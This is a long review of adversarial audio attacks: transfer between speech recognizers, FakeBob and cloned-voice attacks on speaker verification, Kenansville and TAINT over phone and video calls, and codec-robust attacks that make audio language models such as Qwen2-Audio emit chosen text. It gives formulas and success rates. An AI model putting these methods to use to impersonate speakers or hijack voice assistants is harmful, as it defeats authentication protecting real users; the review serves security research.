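Many recognizers can start from the same pretrained network, so an attack on one might work on the others. Wav2vec 2.0, for example, is first trained on speech without transcripts (self-supervised learning), and developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why CommanderSong's examples, built on Kaldi, fooled iFlytek but not DeepSpeech. They thought iFlytek might be using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model, and that fine-tuning would leave the decision boundaries mostly unchanged. They didn't test this, and NI-Occam's results don't fit it well, because its examples also came from Kaldi but worked no better on iFlytek's assistant than on Siri or Cortana.

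The 16 open recognizers that Fang and colleagues attacked allow a better comparison. Every command worked on every model, so the models differ in how quiet the perturbation could be. The averages below group the results by network type and by each recognizer's relation to the four models used to build the attack.

| Target models | Relation to the four models | Network type | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
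| Six larger Conformers | Larger versions of two of them | Transformer | 23.2 dB |
| Four Whisper models | None; OpenAI trained them separately | Transformer | 21.4 dB |
| Four larger ContextNet and Citrinet models | Larger versions of the other two | Convolutional | 15.8 dB |
| Jasper and QuartzNet | No version among the four | Convolutional | 13.3 dB |

Perturbations could be about 2 dB quieter when the target was related to one of the four models, while the type of network made a difference of 7 to 8 dB. Whisper, which has a different developer and different training data, was easier to fool than the larger versions of ContextNet and Citrinet. Fang and colleagues suggest that more accurate recognizers extract features better and so pick up faint perturbations more easily. Accuracy alone can't explain the pattern, though, because the smallest Whisper model they tested makes more errors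 on LibriSpeech than any of the convolutional models in the table, yet it was fooled by quieter perturbations than all of them.

Larger versions of a model share its design, and probably its training data, but not its weights, so they are less closely related to it than models that share pretraining. These results do show that an attack can transfer to a recognizer that has no known pretrained model in common with the one it was built on.

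Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether attacks transfer better between models that share weights. The strongest evidence that they do is the attack by Ziv and colleagues (2025) on Qwen2-Audio's encoder, but that is closer to a white-box attack on a shared component than to a transfer attack.

Fine-tuning a model may be enough to stop attacks built on the original from working on it. The perturbations that Liao and colleagues (2026) built on Whisper-small did far less damage to adversarially trained versions of it, which presumably started from the same weights. However, those versions were trained specifically to resist such perturbations, so ordinary fine-tuning might well leave a model more vulnerable. The team's vocoder attack still worked on the adversarially trained models.

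Protopopov played the clips from his 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0 back to the same network he had built them on, so his results don't show whether the clips would work on a different one. To test this directly, researchers could build an attack on a pretrained network, then try it on two recognizers, one fine-tuned from that network and one trained from scratch on the same transcripts.

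## How do attacks on speaker recognition differ?

A speech recognizer outputs a transcript, while a speaker recognizer computes one score for each enrolled person from the whole recording. An attacker therefore has to push one score past a threshold and can leave the words unchanged. If the system asks the user to read a particular sentence, the attacker or someone else reads it, and the perturbation has to change whose voice the system detects without changing the transcript.

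To impersonate an enrolled person, an attacker has to raise that person's score above the threshold and above everyone else's. It is usually easier to avoid recognition, which only requires lowering one's own score. In one of the tests described below, loud white noise alone made a system reject 97% of genuine speech. A speaker who wants to avoid recognition needs a crafted perturbation only if they also want to sound normal to other people. In closed-set identification, a speaker can avoid recognition only by passing for another enrolled person. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) uses "targeted attack" only for impersonation, where the real speaker and the claimed one differ.

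### An early white-box attack on verification

Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018), in *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, attacked a neural network that they had trained themselves. It turns each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. At enrollment, the system averages the embeddings of a person's recordings into one vector $v$. It compares a new recording's embedding $u$ with that average by the angle between them:

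$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The network then scales and shifts this similarity to get the probability that the claimed person is speaking. The attack takes one step in the direction that increases the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \, \ell(g(x, X^k),\, y)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the network's probability, $X^k$ is the set of enrollment recordings, and $y$ is the correct answer. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could not make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence. But speaker verification has only two possible answers, so a step that makes the right one less likely makes the wrong one more likely.

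The team altered the acoustic features and rebuilt a waveform from them. They tested the attack on two speech datasets, YOHO and NTIMIT, and trained one model on each kind of feature.

| Speech collection | Features | Impostors accepted before the attack | Impostors accepted after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOHO | Mel spectrum | 1.5% | 69.8% |
| YOHO | MFCC | 4.9% | 94.6% |
| NTIMIT | Mel spectrum | 11.0% | 79.2% |
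| NTIMIT | MFCC | 1.7% | 82.1% |

The same step also pushes genuine users toward rejection. Kreuk and colleagues don't report that rate, but about half of their test pairs were genuine, so it can be estimated from the overall accuracy and the impostor figures in the table. On the MFCC models, accuracy fell to 25.75% for YOHO and 10.2% for NTIMIT, which implies that the system rejected roughly half of the genuine speakers in YOHO and nearly all of those in NTIMIT. The system was already weak before the attack, rejecting about a fifth of genuine speakers in YOHO and a third in NTIMIT. Kreuk and colleagues attribute this weakness to the small amount of training data.

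Eight listeners judged each of 50 pairs of clips and matched a clip to the correct version 54% of the time, close to guessing. However, the unaltered clips had also been through the rebuilding step, which adds its own distortion. The result shows that the perturbation was hard to hear on top of that distortion, but it doesn't show whether listeners would miss it in natural speech.

Kreuk and colleagues found that clips made on one model also worked on others. Clips made on the YOHO model with mel-spectrum features raised the false acceptance rate of the MFCC model from 16% to 46%. Clips made with a model trained on NTIMIT raised the rate from 12% to 46%. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues got no such transfer when the target was an unrelated sentence, but far less can go wrong in transfer when the target is a yes-or-no answer. Kreuk and colleagues did not play any of their clips through a loudspeaker.

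### How FakeBob finds a hidden threshold

FakeBob, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the system to return a score for each enrolled speaker as well as its decision. Unlike the confidence values of transcription services, a speaker's score shows directly how close a clip is to passing as that speaker.

For open-set identification, the attacker who wants to pass as speaker $t$ minimizes

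$$f(x) = \max\Big\{ \max\big(\theta,\; \max_{i \ne t} S_i(x)\big) - S_t(x),\; -\kappa \Big\}$$

where $S_i(x)$ is the score for speaker $i$, $\theta$ is the threshold and $\kappa$ is a safety margin. Take the invented example from the first section, with a threshold of 0.7 and a clip that scores 0.6 for Bob and 0.4 for Alice. An attacker who wants to pass as Alice must beat the threshold, so the loss is $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$. Closed-set identification has no threshold, so only Bob's score stands in the way and the loss is 0.2. In verification against Alice's model, there is no Bob, and the loss is again 0.3. With a positive $\kappa$, the search continues after the clip has passed, until Alice's score clears the limit by that margin.

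The service doesn't reveal $\theta$, so FakeBob estimates it. It starts with a voice clip that the system rejects and takes the clip's highest score as a first guess. It then raises the guess by a tenth and alters the clip until the score reaches the new guess, repeating these steps until the system accepts the clip. The accepted clip's score becomes the estimate, which the attacker knows is high enough. The estimates were close to the true thresholds, for example 1.47 against 1.45 for the i-vector system described below, and none of the five took longer than 13.4 minutes.

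Estimating the threshold $\theta$ matters less in verification than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. There, $\theta$ is a constant in the loss, so it affects when the search can stop but not its direction. An attacker who wants to pass with no margin can stop as soon as the system accepts the clip. The estimate is more useful when the attacker wants a margin, or in open-set identification, where it shows whether the threshold or another enrolled speaker's score is the obstacle.

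To find the direction itself, the program adds small random noises $u_j$ to the clip, queries the system with each version, and combines the results:

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x + \sigma u_j)\, u_j$$

The program tests noises in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$. If adding $u$ gives a lower loss than subtracting it, the pair contributes a push toward $u$. Taori and colleagues estimated the slope for one audio sample at a time, whereas each query here gives some information about all the samples. The program then moves each sample a small step in the direction estimated to lower the loss and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues used 50 queries for each step.

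### What FakeBob achieved with files

FakeBob's main tests used two speaker recognizers from Kaldi. One is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a statistical model of the sounds a voice tends to produce. The other uses statistical methods to compress a recording into a short list of numbers called an i-vector. FakeBob succeeded in 99% of attempts on both systems in all three tasks. The query counts in the table are converted from the average number of steps.

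| Task | i-vector, average queries | i-vector, SNR | GMM, average queries | GMM, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | 6,200 | 30.2 dB | 2,000 | 29.3 dB |
| Open-set identification | 4,300 | 31.5 dB | 1,900 | 31.4 dB |
| Verification | 4,200 | 31.6 dB | 1,950 | 31.4 dB |

*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) reports that FakeBob needs about 5,000 queries, which is a fair middle value for the i-vector system. On the open-set version of that system, FakeBob took about 1,600 queries to pass as an enrolled speaker of the same gender and about 7,000 to pass as one of the other gender. Estimating the threshold would add roughly 1,200 queries at the speed of these tests, but an attacker needs to do it only once per system.

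The tests involved few people (five enrolled speakers and, for the two tasks with a threshold, four impostors). Chen and colleagues also set the threshold so loosely that the systems accepted about one impostor recording in ten without any attack, though they found similar results with a threshold at the equal error rate. Their test on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system that returns scores, better answers the objection about loose thresholds, because its false acceptance and false rejection rates were only 0.15%. FakeBob succeeded in all 100 attempts on it, with an average of at most 2,500 queries.

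Microsoft's Azure service returned only a name and a rough confidence level, so Chen and colleagues built clips on their own GMM system and tested whether they transferred to Azure. Azure's open-set identification named the chosen person for 26% of the clips and some enrolled person for 41%. Louder perturbations raised these rates to 34% and 57% but lowered the SNR to 2.2 dB, which means the voice had less than twice the power of the noise.

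Azure's verification service was much harder to fool. It rejected 190 of 200 clips as too noisy and accepted one of the remaining ten. The paper reports a 10% success rate, which counts only those ten clips. The rate for all 200 is 0.5%.

Transfer between the Kaldi systems depended on how much they differed. Clips made on one i-vector system for open-set identification always fooled five others that differed from it in one design setting. They fooled an i-vector system trained on different speech in 67.5% of cases, a neural x-vector system in 40%, and the GMM system in 5%. Clips made on the GMM system fooled the original i-vector system in 62% of cases. The perturbations in these clips were much louder than those in the table above, so the rates don't apply to nearly inaudible perturbations.

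### FakeBob through a loudspeaker

For the over-the-air test, Chen and colleagues played the clips in a room 10 metres long, 4 metres wide and 3.5 metres high, recorded them with a phone and sent the recordings to the recognizer as files. They allowed louder perturbations and required a larger margin $\kappa$, so that a clip could lose some of its score during playback and recording and still pass. They didn't model echoes or noise during the search, because both depend on the equipment and the place.

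From 1 metre, with a portable speaker and an iPhone 6 Plus, the success rate was 76 to 100% on the i-vector system and 90 to 100% on the GMM system, depending on the task. Under these conditions, the GMM system rejected 62% of genuine speech in verification and 65% in open-set identification, but accepted every attack clip in both tasks. This is probably because the attacker had optimized the clips to score well above the threshold, while a real user's voice has no such margin.

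On Azure's open-set identification, 70% of the clips played through the air worked. But the team played only clips that had already fooled Azure as files, and only 26% of its clips had done so, so an attacker who couldn't test clips first would have succeeded with about 18%.

Distance reduced the success rate quickly. The table shows the open-set i-vector system in a fairly quiet room.

| Distance | Attack clips accepted as the target | Genuine speech rejected |
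|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 m | 100% | 0% |
| 2 m | 70% | 5% |
| 4 m | 40% | 10% |
| 8 m | 10% | 32% |

Equipment mattered less. With the iPhone as the microphone, the success rate was 100% for a laptop and the portable speaker and 89% for a broadcast speaker. With an Oppo phone, it was 78% for the laptop, 80% for the portable speaker and 75% for the broadcast speaker. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rates were higher with the iPhone because it recorded better sound.

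Background noise disrupted the attack more than it disrupted ordinary use, until the noise became very loud. The team played the clips at 65 dB. With white noise at 45 dB, 75% of attack clips still worked, and the system rejected 5% of genuine speech. At 60 dB, the figures were 57% and 30%, and at 65 dB they were 20% and 40%. At 75 dB, only 2% of attack clips worked, but the system also rejected 97% of genuine speech, which made it unusable. With recorded bus, restaurant or music sounds at 60 dB, 48 to 66% of attack clips worked.

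The attack clips that worked over the air usually sounded noisy to listeners. In an online test with 108 valid responses, 84.8% of answers described these clips as noisy, compared with 10.7% for ordinary recordings. Another 161 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a pair included an attack clip that worked over the air, listeners judged the speakers to be different in 54.0% of answers, although the voice was the same. They also did so in 42.2% of answers for two ordinary recordings of one person. Because they were so unreliable at matching unfamiliar voices, the test is weak evidence on whether the attack clips still sound like the same person. Someone who knows the speaker might do much better.

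Unlike FakeBob, which relied on louder clips, *Practical Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020) modelled the room. With full access to an x-vector system's weights, the team included estimated room impulse responses when optimizing the perturbation, as Yakura and Sakuma had done for speech recognition. They reported success rates of 98% for audio files and 50% over the air, using speech from 109 people. An attacker has more rivals to outscore in a larger group than in FakeBob's group of five, so the result doesn't show that modelling the room works less well than playing louder clips.

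### Training a substitute on a cloned voice

FakeBob's direct version needs scores, which a smart speaker doesn't return. Occam needs only the decision, but each of its many queries to a smart speaker would have to go through the air. Duan and colleagues wanted to avoid queries. Their attacker has only a few seconds of the victim's speech, which is too little to train a speaker recognizer.

Duan and colleagues use voice conversion software to make more speech in the victim's voice. The software takes a recording of one person and a short sample of another, and produces the first person's words in the second person's voice. They call the result parrot speech. They start from a speaker whose pitch is close to the victim's, and run the output through the software again several times to strengthen the resemblance.

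To check the quality of the parrot speech, they enrolled 24 people in a test recognizer and counted how often it identified the speech as the victim's. With the best of five conversion programs, it did so 54% of the time with a 2-second sample, 87.5% with 4 seconds and 91.7% with 8 seconds, and longer samples added little.

The attacker trains several small neural networks to tell the parrot speech from recordings of other people. These networks stand in for the target, and the attacker now has their weights. The perturbation is a mixture of everyday sounds, such as a brook or hail, with the pitch of each sound shifted. If $\delta_k$ is one of these sounds and $\gamma_k$ its volume, the search solves

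$$\min_{\gamma} \; \sum_{n} w_n\, J_n\Big(x + \sum_k \gamma_k \delta_k,\; t\Big) - c\, Q\Big(x,\; x + \sum_k \gamma_k \delta_k\Big)$$

$J_n$ is the loss of the $n$th network for the victim's identity $t$, and $w_n$ is that network's weight. $Q$ predicts how listeners would rate the altered clip's similarity to the original, on a scale from 1 to 7. The paper prints the last term with a plus sign, which would reward clips that sound worse, so the team probably used a minus sign.

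Everyday sounds transferred better than computed noise. When the team built clips on one network and tried them on another, the second network took 23 to 27% of the clips with everyday sounds for the same wrong person, compared with 10 to 14% of those with computed noise. One possible reason is that the search adjusts only a few dozen volumes, which leaves much less room to exploit the quirks of a single network than changing every audio sample separately would.

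In the file tests, a threshold helped the defender. On four recognizers, the attack's average success rate for a victim of the same gender was 78% in closed-set identification, but 55% in open-set identification and 54% in verification. The rates were 79%, 57% and 57% on ECAPA-TDNN, a neural recognizer from 2020 and the most recent of the four, which was no harder to fool than the GMM system.

For the over-the-air test, Duan and colleagues played clips to three smart speakers from half a metre away. Each row of the table covers 24 attempts, half of them involving a victim of the same gender. QFA2SR also sends no queries, but it requires speech from every enrolled person, not only the victim.

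| Device and task | FakeBob | Occam | QFA2SR | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo, open-set identification | 0 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Amazon Echo, verification | 0 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Google Home, verification | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Apple HomePod, verification | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Total of 96 | 3 | 10 | 26 | 51 |

The paper's headline success rates, 47.9% for victims of the other gender and 58.3% for victims of the same gender, are averages. Each device's result comes from only 12 attempts, so seven successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The totals are more reliable, and the lead over the other attacks is too large to be chance.

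The enrolled speakers were six synthetic voices from Google's text-to-speech service. This avoided recording anyone, but the test doesn't show how well the attack would work on real users, whose voices vary more between recordings.

FakeBob's 3 successes out of 96 are far below the results in its own paper. The file tests show a similar gap. Duan and colleagues measured an average success rate of 11.3% for FakeBob against victims of the same gender, where Chen and colleagues had reported 99%. The likely reason is that Duan and colleagues used FakeBob as a transfer attack, without letting it query the target. If so, the comparison is fair for smart speakers, which hide their scores, but it is weak evidence about systems that return them.

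Duan and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, making 96 attempts with each version. Without parrot speech, when the stand-in networks had only the real 8-second sample of the victim, the success rate on the devices fell from 53% to 31%. Using a single stand-in network lowered it by about as much. Six networks of one design reached 44 to 46%, and it took a mixture of two designs to reach 53%. Fang and colleagues' attack on speech recognizers depended less on using several models.

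Parrot speech alone fooled the test recognizer about 92% of the time, more often than the adversarial clips fooled any of the four recognizers in the file tests. The systems differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker could simply play the cloned voice and would need the adversarial clips only when someone nearby would recognize the victim's voice. Forty-five volunteers rated the adversarial clips 5.39 out of 7 on average for similarity to the original clip when the attacker and victim had the same gender. QFA2SR's clips scored 3.62.

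When Duan and colleagues reported the attack, Google confirmed the voice mismatch but closed the case, saying the attack requires an added malicious device.

### When one utterance has to pass several checks

Chen and colleagues suggested a defence based on the difference between speech and speaker recognition. The system asks the user to read a newly generated sentence, then checks the words with a speech recognizer and the voice with a speaker recognizer. An attacker can't prepare a clip for an unknown sentence, and a perturbation strong enough to change the recognized speaker may also spoil the transcript. If the sentences come from a small set, though, the attacker could prepare a clip for each.

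*Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) gets around this by having the attacker read the requested sentence aloud while a loudspeaker plays a separate perturbation. A replay detector should find less evidence of replay than if the whole clip came from a loudspeaker. The perturbation must work with any sentence and leave the words intelligible to the speech recognizer. A two-step search optimizes it for both requirements and includes estimated room impulse responses. The attack succeeded in a physical test. AdvPulse also plays a short sound over live speech, but it doesn't have to preserve the words for a second system.

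The third possible check is an anti-spoofing detector, which looks for signs that a voice is synthetic or recorded. Research on current systems increasingly studies attacks on both this detector and the speaker recognizer. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes a query attack called SiFDetectCracker, which changes only the silences and background noise in a clip and succeeded over 80% of the time. Some detectors rely on those parts, while the speaker recognizer relies on the voice, so the changes fool the detector without affecting speaker recognition. Another attack, from 2023, used simple signal processing and fooled both checks when played through a loudspeaker, but it was less effective against Wav2Vec 2.0.

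SiFMimicEvader trains a substitute copy of the detector and attacks that copy. The Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack, another black-box method in the survey, also aims to get past the detector and the recognizer together. Some attacks still target the recognizer's score, as in the 2026 paper *Scores Know Bobs Voice*.

Passing the speaker check can make it harder to pass the detector. A cloned voice easily reaches the speaker threshold but carries traces of synthesis. An adversarial clip made from a real recording avoids these traces but may need a perturbation loud enough to trip a noise check, as happened with Azure. Clips played through the air also carry traces of the loudspeaker, which *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* examines.

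## Which attacks survive phone lines, internet calls and compression?

Phone and internet calls are a third route into speech systems such as a bank's voice check, a meeting's transcription service or an automatic wiretap. The audio does not have to be played through a loudspeaker into a room, but the samples that arrive differ from those the caller sent. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, reviewed thirteen earlier attacks, including Houdini, CommanderSong and Carlini and Wagner's, and found no demonstration that any of them worked over a telephone network.

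### What a call does to a sound

An ordinary phone call carries 8,000 samples a second, half as many as DeepSpeech takes in, so nothing above 4,000 Hz gets through. A codec then compresses the sound, and the network sends it in small packets. Some packets arrive late or never, so the receiving software has to fill the gaps.

A codec saves space by storing less precisely the parts of a sound that people barely notice. In an invented example, suppose a moment of speech has a strength of 60 at 500 Hz and 3 at 5,000 Hz, and an attacker's perturbation adds 6 to each. The codec rounds to the nearest 2 at 500 Hz and to the nearest 20 at 5,000 Hz, which matters less for speech. At 500 Hz, 66 stays 66, so the perturbation survives intact. At 5,000 Hz, both 3 and 9 round to 0, so the perturbation is lost.

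Quiet perturbations are among the first to be lost because they are often smaller than the rounding step. Perturbations hidden by masking are probably even more vulnerable, because Schönherr and colleagues took their hearing thresholds from the same model that MP3 encoders use to discard sound. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed the speech codecs Speex and Opus as a better defence than MP3 because they are designed for voices.

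In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much of a perturbation's shape survives Opus compression at a low rate, 16 kilobits per second (kbps). The part below 400 Hz scored about 0.76 and the part above 4,000 Hz about 0.3, where 1 means the shape is unchanged.

Video calls add further processing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *When Evil Calls*, sent test sounds through Zoom, Microsoft Teams, Skype, Webex and Google Meet. All five weakened the lowest and highest frequencies. Skype also sharply weakened the band between 1,800 and 2,000 Hz, probably because its noise suppression treated a steady tone as noise. The same clip arrived slightly different each time, even when one computer passed it to the call digitally. Sound quality was stable on a good connection but fell sharply on a poor one.

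An attacker can prepare for some of the effects of packet loss and compression. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) describes an attack over the telephone network on detectors of fake voices. It uses an Opus option that sends redundant data, so the receiver can recover from a small share of lost packets. The attacker also passes the voice through the codec first and computes the perturbation for the output.

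### Kenansville: removing what people don't need

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues designed the Kenansville attack for a caller who wants to stop a government's software from transcribing a call while keeping it understandable to the other person. The attack removes the weakest parts of the voice and adds nothing, on the theory that recognizers rely on those parts and people don't.

The program splits a recording into its frequency components $f_k$ with a Fourier transform, sets every component weaker than a threshold $\theta$ to zero, and rebuilds the sound from the rest:

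$$\tilde{f}_k = \begin{cases} f_k & \text{if } |f_k| \ge \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program then submits the result to a recognizer. It raises $\theta$ if the transcript is still right, and lowers $\theta$ to restore some quality if the transcript is wrong. Each query halves the remaining range of thresholds. A one-second word has about 8,000 distinct frequencies, and 13 halvings are enough to choose among 8,192 thresholds, so a limit of 15 queries has little effect on the result. A second version uses singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which splits the sound into patterns found in the recording itself, and discards the weakest patterns.

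The team altered recordings of 1,000 common English words and tested them on five recognizers, including two from Google. Every recognizer got at least 85% of the words wrong while the distortion stayed within the team's limit for understandable speech, which was the average distortion added by GSM, the codec of 2G phones. The team measured distortion as mean squared error, which is a poor guide to what a person hears. Google's model for phone calls was harder to fool than its ordinary one, probably because Google had trained it on noisy audio. White noise worked much less well. It made Google's service get only 35% of 100 words wrong, and the noisy audio scored 1.06 on a standard scale of call quality that runs from 1 (worst) to 5.

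Changing a single speech sound could ruin the transcript of a sentence. In 240 recorded sentences, the team altered one sound at a time, lasting about 31 milliseconds on average, by discarding half of its components. Vowels were the most vulnerable to the Fourier version of the attack. The team suggests this is because recognizers depend too heavily on the regular pattern of strong frequencies that identifies a vowel. The error also spread to later words, since recognizers use earlier words to predict what follows. With one sound altered, Wit, Facebook's service, transcribed "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". Measured by the overlap between transcripts before and after the change, Wit's transcripts lost roughly seven words in ten, and those from Google's ordinary model lost roughly two in ten.

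The same change made Microsoft's speaker identification service name the wrong person. The team estimates that a caller would need to alter about one sound in every eight words to avoid identification.

### Why Kenansville carries between systems, and how it did over a phone

A caller can't query a wiretap's speech recognizer, so an attack developed on another recognizer has to transfer to it. The table gives the estimated chance that a word altered until it fooled one recognizer would also fool another.

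| Altered to fool | Google, phone model | Google, ordinary model | Wit | Sphinx | DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone model | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Sphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

These figures are the share of the first recognizer's clips whose distortion reached the average needed to fool the second. They are not counts of words that transferred, because a clip could reach that average and still be transcribed correctly, for example if the distortion fell on a sound that the second recognizer handles well. The pattern is still plausible, because a clip distorted enough to fool a strong recognizer will usually fool a weak one too.

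Carlini and Wagner's examples failed to transfer even between copies of DeepSpeech, but they had to make the model output one particular sentence. Kenansville only has to cause a transcription error, and it removes information before the network can use it. When the Kenansville team traced altered words through a version of DeepSpeech, the difference from the original words was largest in the early layers, which extract features. The later layers reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

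For the telephone test, the team took clips that had already fooled a recognizer, sent them through AT&T's mobile network and the internet to an iPhone, and submitted the recordings to the same recognizers. Clips made with the Fourier transform generally survived better than SSA clips, although DeepSpeech and Wit recovered many of them. The team thinks the network's compression blurs the finer changes that SSA makes. The team describes no comparison with unaltered words sent over the same connection, so the call itself may have caused some of the errors.

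Sixty-one people also answered an automated call and wrote down a one-minute conversation, parts of which the team had altered. Their average accuracy was 98% on the unaltered speech and 90% on the altered speech. The paper reports no significant difference because the p-value, 0.024, was above the team's threshold of 0.01. It is below the more usual 0.05, so the altered speech was probably a little harder to follow.

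The calls used prepared recordings. To protect a live conversation, software would have to find and alter vowels as the caller speaks. A phone can compute a Fourier transform in about half a millisecond, but the team did not build or time the whole process.

### TAINT: a chosen sentence through a video call

Liu and colleagues designed TAINT to make speech recognition at the far end of a call output a sentence the attacker chooses. The attacker can join a call and play a sound that puts false words into its automatic transcript, or one that comes out of another participant's loudspeaker and gives a command to a voice assistant in that person's room. The attack needs only the final text from the target service.

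The team first tried older attacks through Zoom. Five of them (CommanderSong, Metamorph, Devil's Whisper, and the attacks by Yakura and Sakuma and by Taori and colleagues) produced the target in none of ten attempts. Several of these were designed for DeepSpeech or Kaldi, but the team sent the recordings to a commercial service, so those attacks might have failed without Zoom as well. Occam, a better test of the channel, still worked every time, but its average SNR fell from 15.3 dB without the call to 9.4 dB with it, so the perturbation had about four times the power.

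TAINT starts from a mixture of a spoken command and an everyday noise, such as a siren or an aeroplane, then makes the command quieter while checking that the service still returns it. Like PhantomSound, it tries random changes to estimate a direction. Here each trial passes through the call, which distorts every copy differently, so some answers mislead the search. TAINT smooths its estimates:

$$G_t = \nabla L_t + (1-\alpha)\,(G_{t-1} - \nabla L_{t-1})$$

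$\nabla L_t$ is the newest gradient estimate, $G_t$ is the direction the search follows, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the earlier estimates the search keeps. At $\alpha = 1$, the search would use only the newest estimate. A filter also keeps the perturbation within the frequencies that calls transmit.

With at most 1,500 queries per clip, TAINT made four transcription services return all ten target commands over each of the five platforms. As with Occam, the search starts from audio that already works, so a high success rate is expected and the SNR is more informative. For the device results below, a loudspeaker played the clips within half a metre of the device. Each count covers ten commands on five platforms. IBM has no assistant, so it received recordings instead.

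| Company | Transcript only, average SNR | Device obeyed on first play | Device obeyed within three plays | Device clips, average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 16.7 dB | 36 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 13.8 dB |
| Microsoft | 14.4 dB | 40 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 12.5 dB |
| Amazon | 13.4 dB | 39 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 12.8 dB |
| IBM | 10.5 dB | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 9.4 dB |

Most of Google Assistant's failures came over Teams, where only five of the ten commands ever worked. Over Zoom, the share of attempts in which it carried out the command on the first play fell from 80% at half a metre to 58% at 1 metre and 45% at 1.5 metres.

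The attack's success rate against Microsoft's transcription service stayed at ten out of ten down to a bandwidth of 0.8 megabits per second with 2% of packets lost, but fell to five out of ten at 0.4 megabits per second with 6% loss. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a bad connection so they could prepare clips without making a call, but they tested this method on only two commands.

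Other people's speech lowered the success rate more. With someone talking in the meeting, the first play worked in one of ten attempts, and it took ten plays to succeed in all ten. Playing a siren ten times in one meeting would attract attention. The SNR of those clips was only about 6 dB, and the attacker also had to keep the sound quieter than the speaker so that Zoom wouldn't highlight the attacker's window. Ninety-five listeners almost never identified the hidden words, but 62% of them were not native English speakers.

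TAINT depends on knowing roughly how the call will change the audio. When the team reduced the sampling rate of ten clips to 16 kHz and restored it, none worked. Rebuilding the clips for 16 kHz raised the success rate to 90%, but rebuilding them for 20 kHz, a wrong guess, raised it to only 40%.

### Attacks on audio language models that withstand codecs

Roh and colleagues wrote that no existing attack had been shown to withstand codecs, which overlooks TAINT. Their attack does extend this work to audio language models, where earlier perturbations had nearly always failed after compression by a neural codec, a network trained to compress sound. They had full access to the weights of three open models: Qwen2-Audio, its successor Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3.

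The attack changes the compressed representation inside a neural codec, EnCodec, much as Bhattacharya and colleagues' generator does. With EnCodec's encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the original clip $x$ and the target text $t$, it solves

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\ell\big(f(C_b(D(E(x)+\delta))),\, t\big)\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$C_b$ compresses the sound with Opus at a random bit rate $b$ between 16 and 128 kbps, then decompresses it. Opus has no usable gradient, so the program runs the real codec in the forward pass and computes gradients as if the codec left the sound unchanged. The finished attack is an ordinary audio file.

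The table shows how often the target text appeared word for word in the model's answer. The middle columns use 50 clips of customers' banking requests. For comparison, the team also ran the same search directly on the waveform at the same SNR of about 5.8 dB. The last column uses 45 music clips, with a false copyright verdict as the target.

| Compression | Qwen2-Audio, speech | Qwen2-Audio, waveform attack | Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | Qwen2.5-Omni, music |
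|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 36% | 29% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 62% | 64% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 76% | 93% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 82% | 100% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% | 80% | 84% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% | 82% | 100% |
| AAC-LC, 64 kbps | 2% | 0% | 54% | 56% |
| AAC-LC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% | 66% | 84% |

The search never used MP3 or AAC-LC, a codec common in streaming, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact codec in advance. MP3 made almost no difference at the same bit rate. AAC-LC stopped the attack on Qwen2-Audio in speech clips but not in music, probably because the bass in music masks the perturbation, so AAC-LC preserves more of it.

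The attacker did need to prepare for some kind of compression. In a separate test on music with Qwen2-Audio, clips made by a search that left out Opus compression worked every time uncompressed but never at 32 kbps or below. Clips made with Opus in the search still worked up to 60% of the time at those rates.

The waveform attack that Roh and colleagues compared with their own was probably weak to begin with. Its success rate was only 26% at 192 kbps, where Opus removes very little, and between 128 and 32 kbps both attacks lost a similar share of their successes. Roh and colleagues instead attribute its failure to compression, since it put 30% of its energy above 4,000 Hz, compared with 12% for theirs. Carlini and Wagner's experience suggests that a longer or better-tuned search might have succeeded much more often at such a low SNR.

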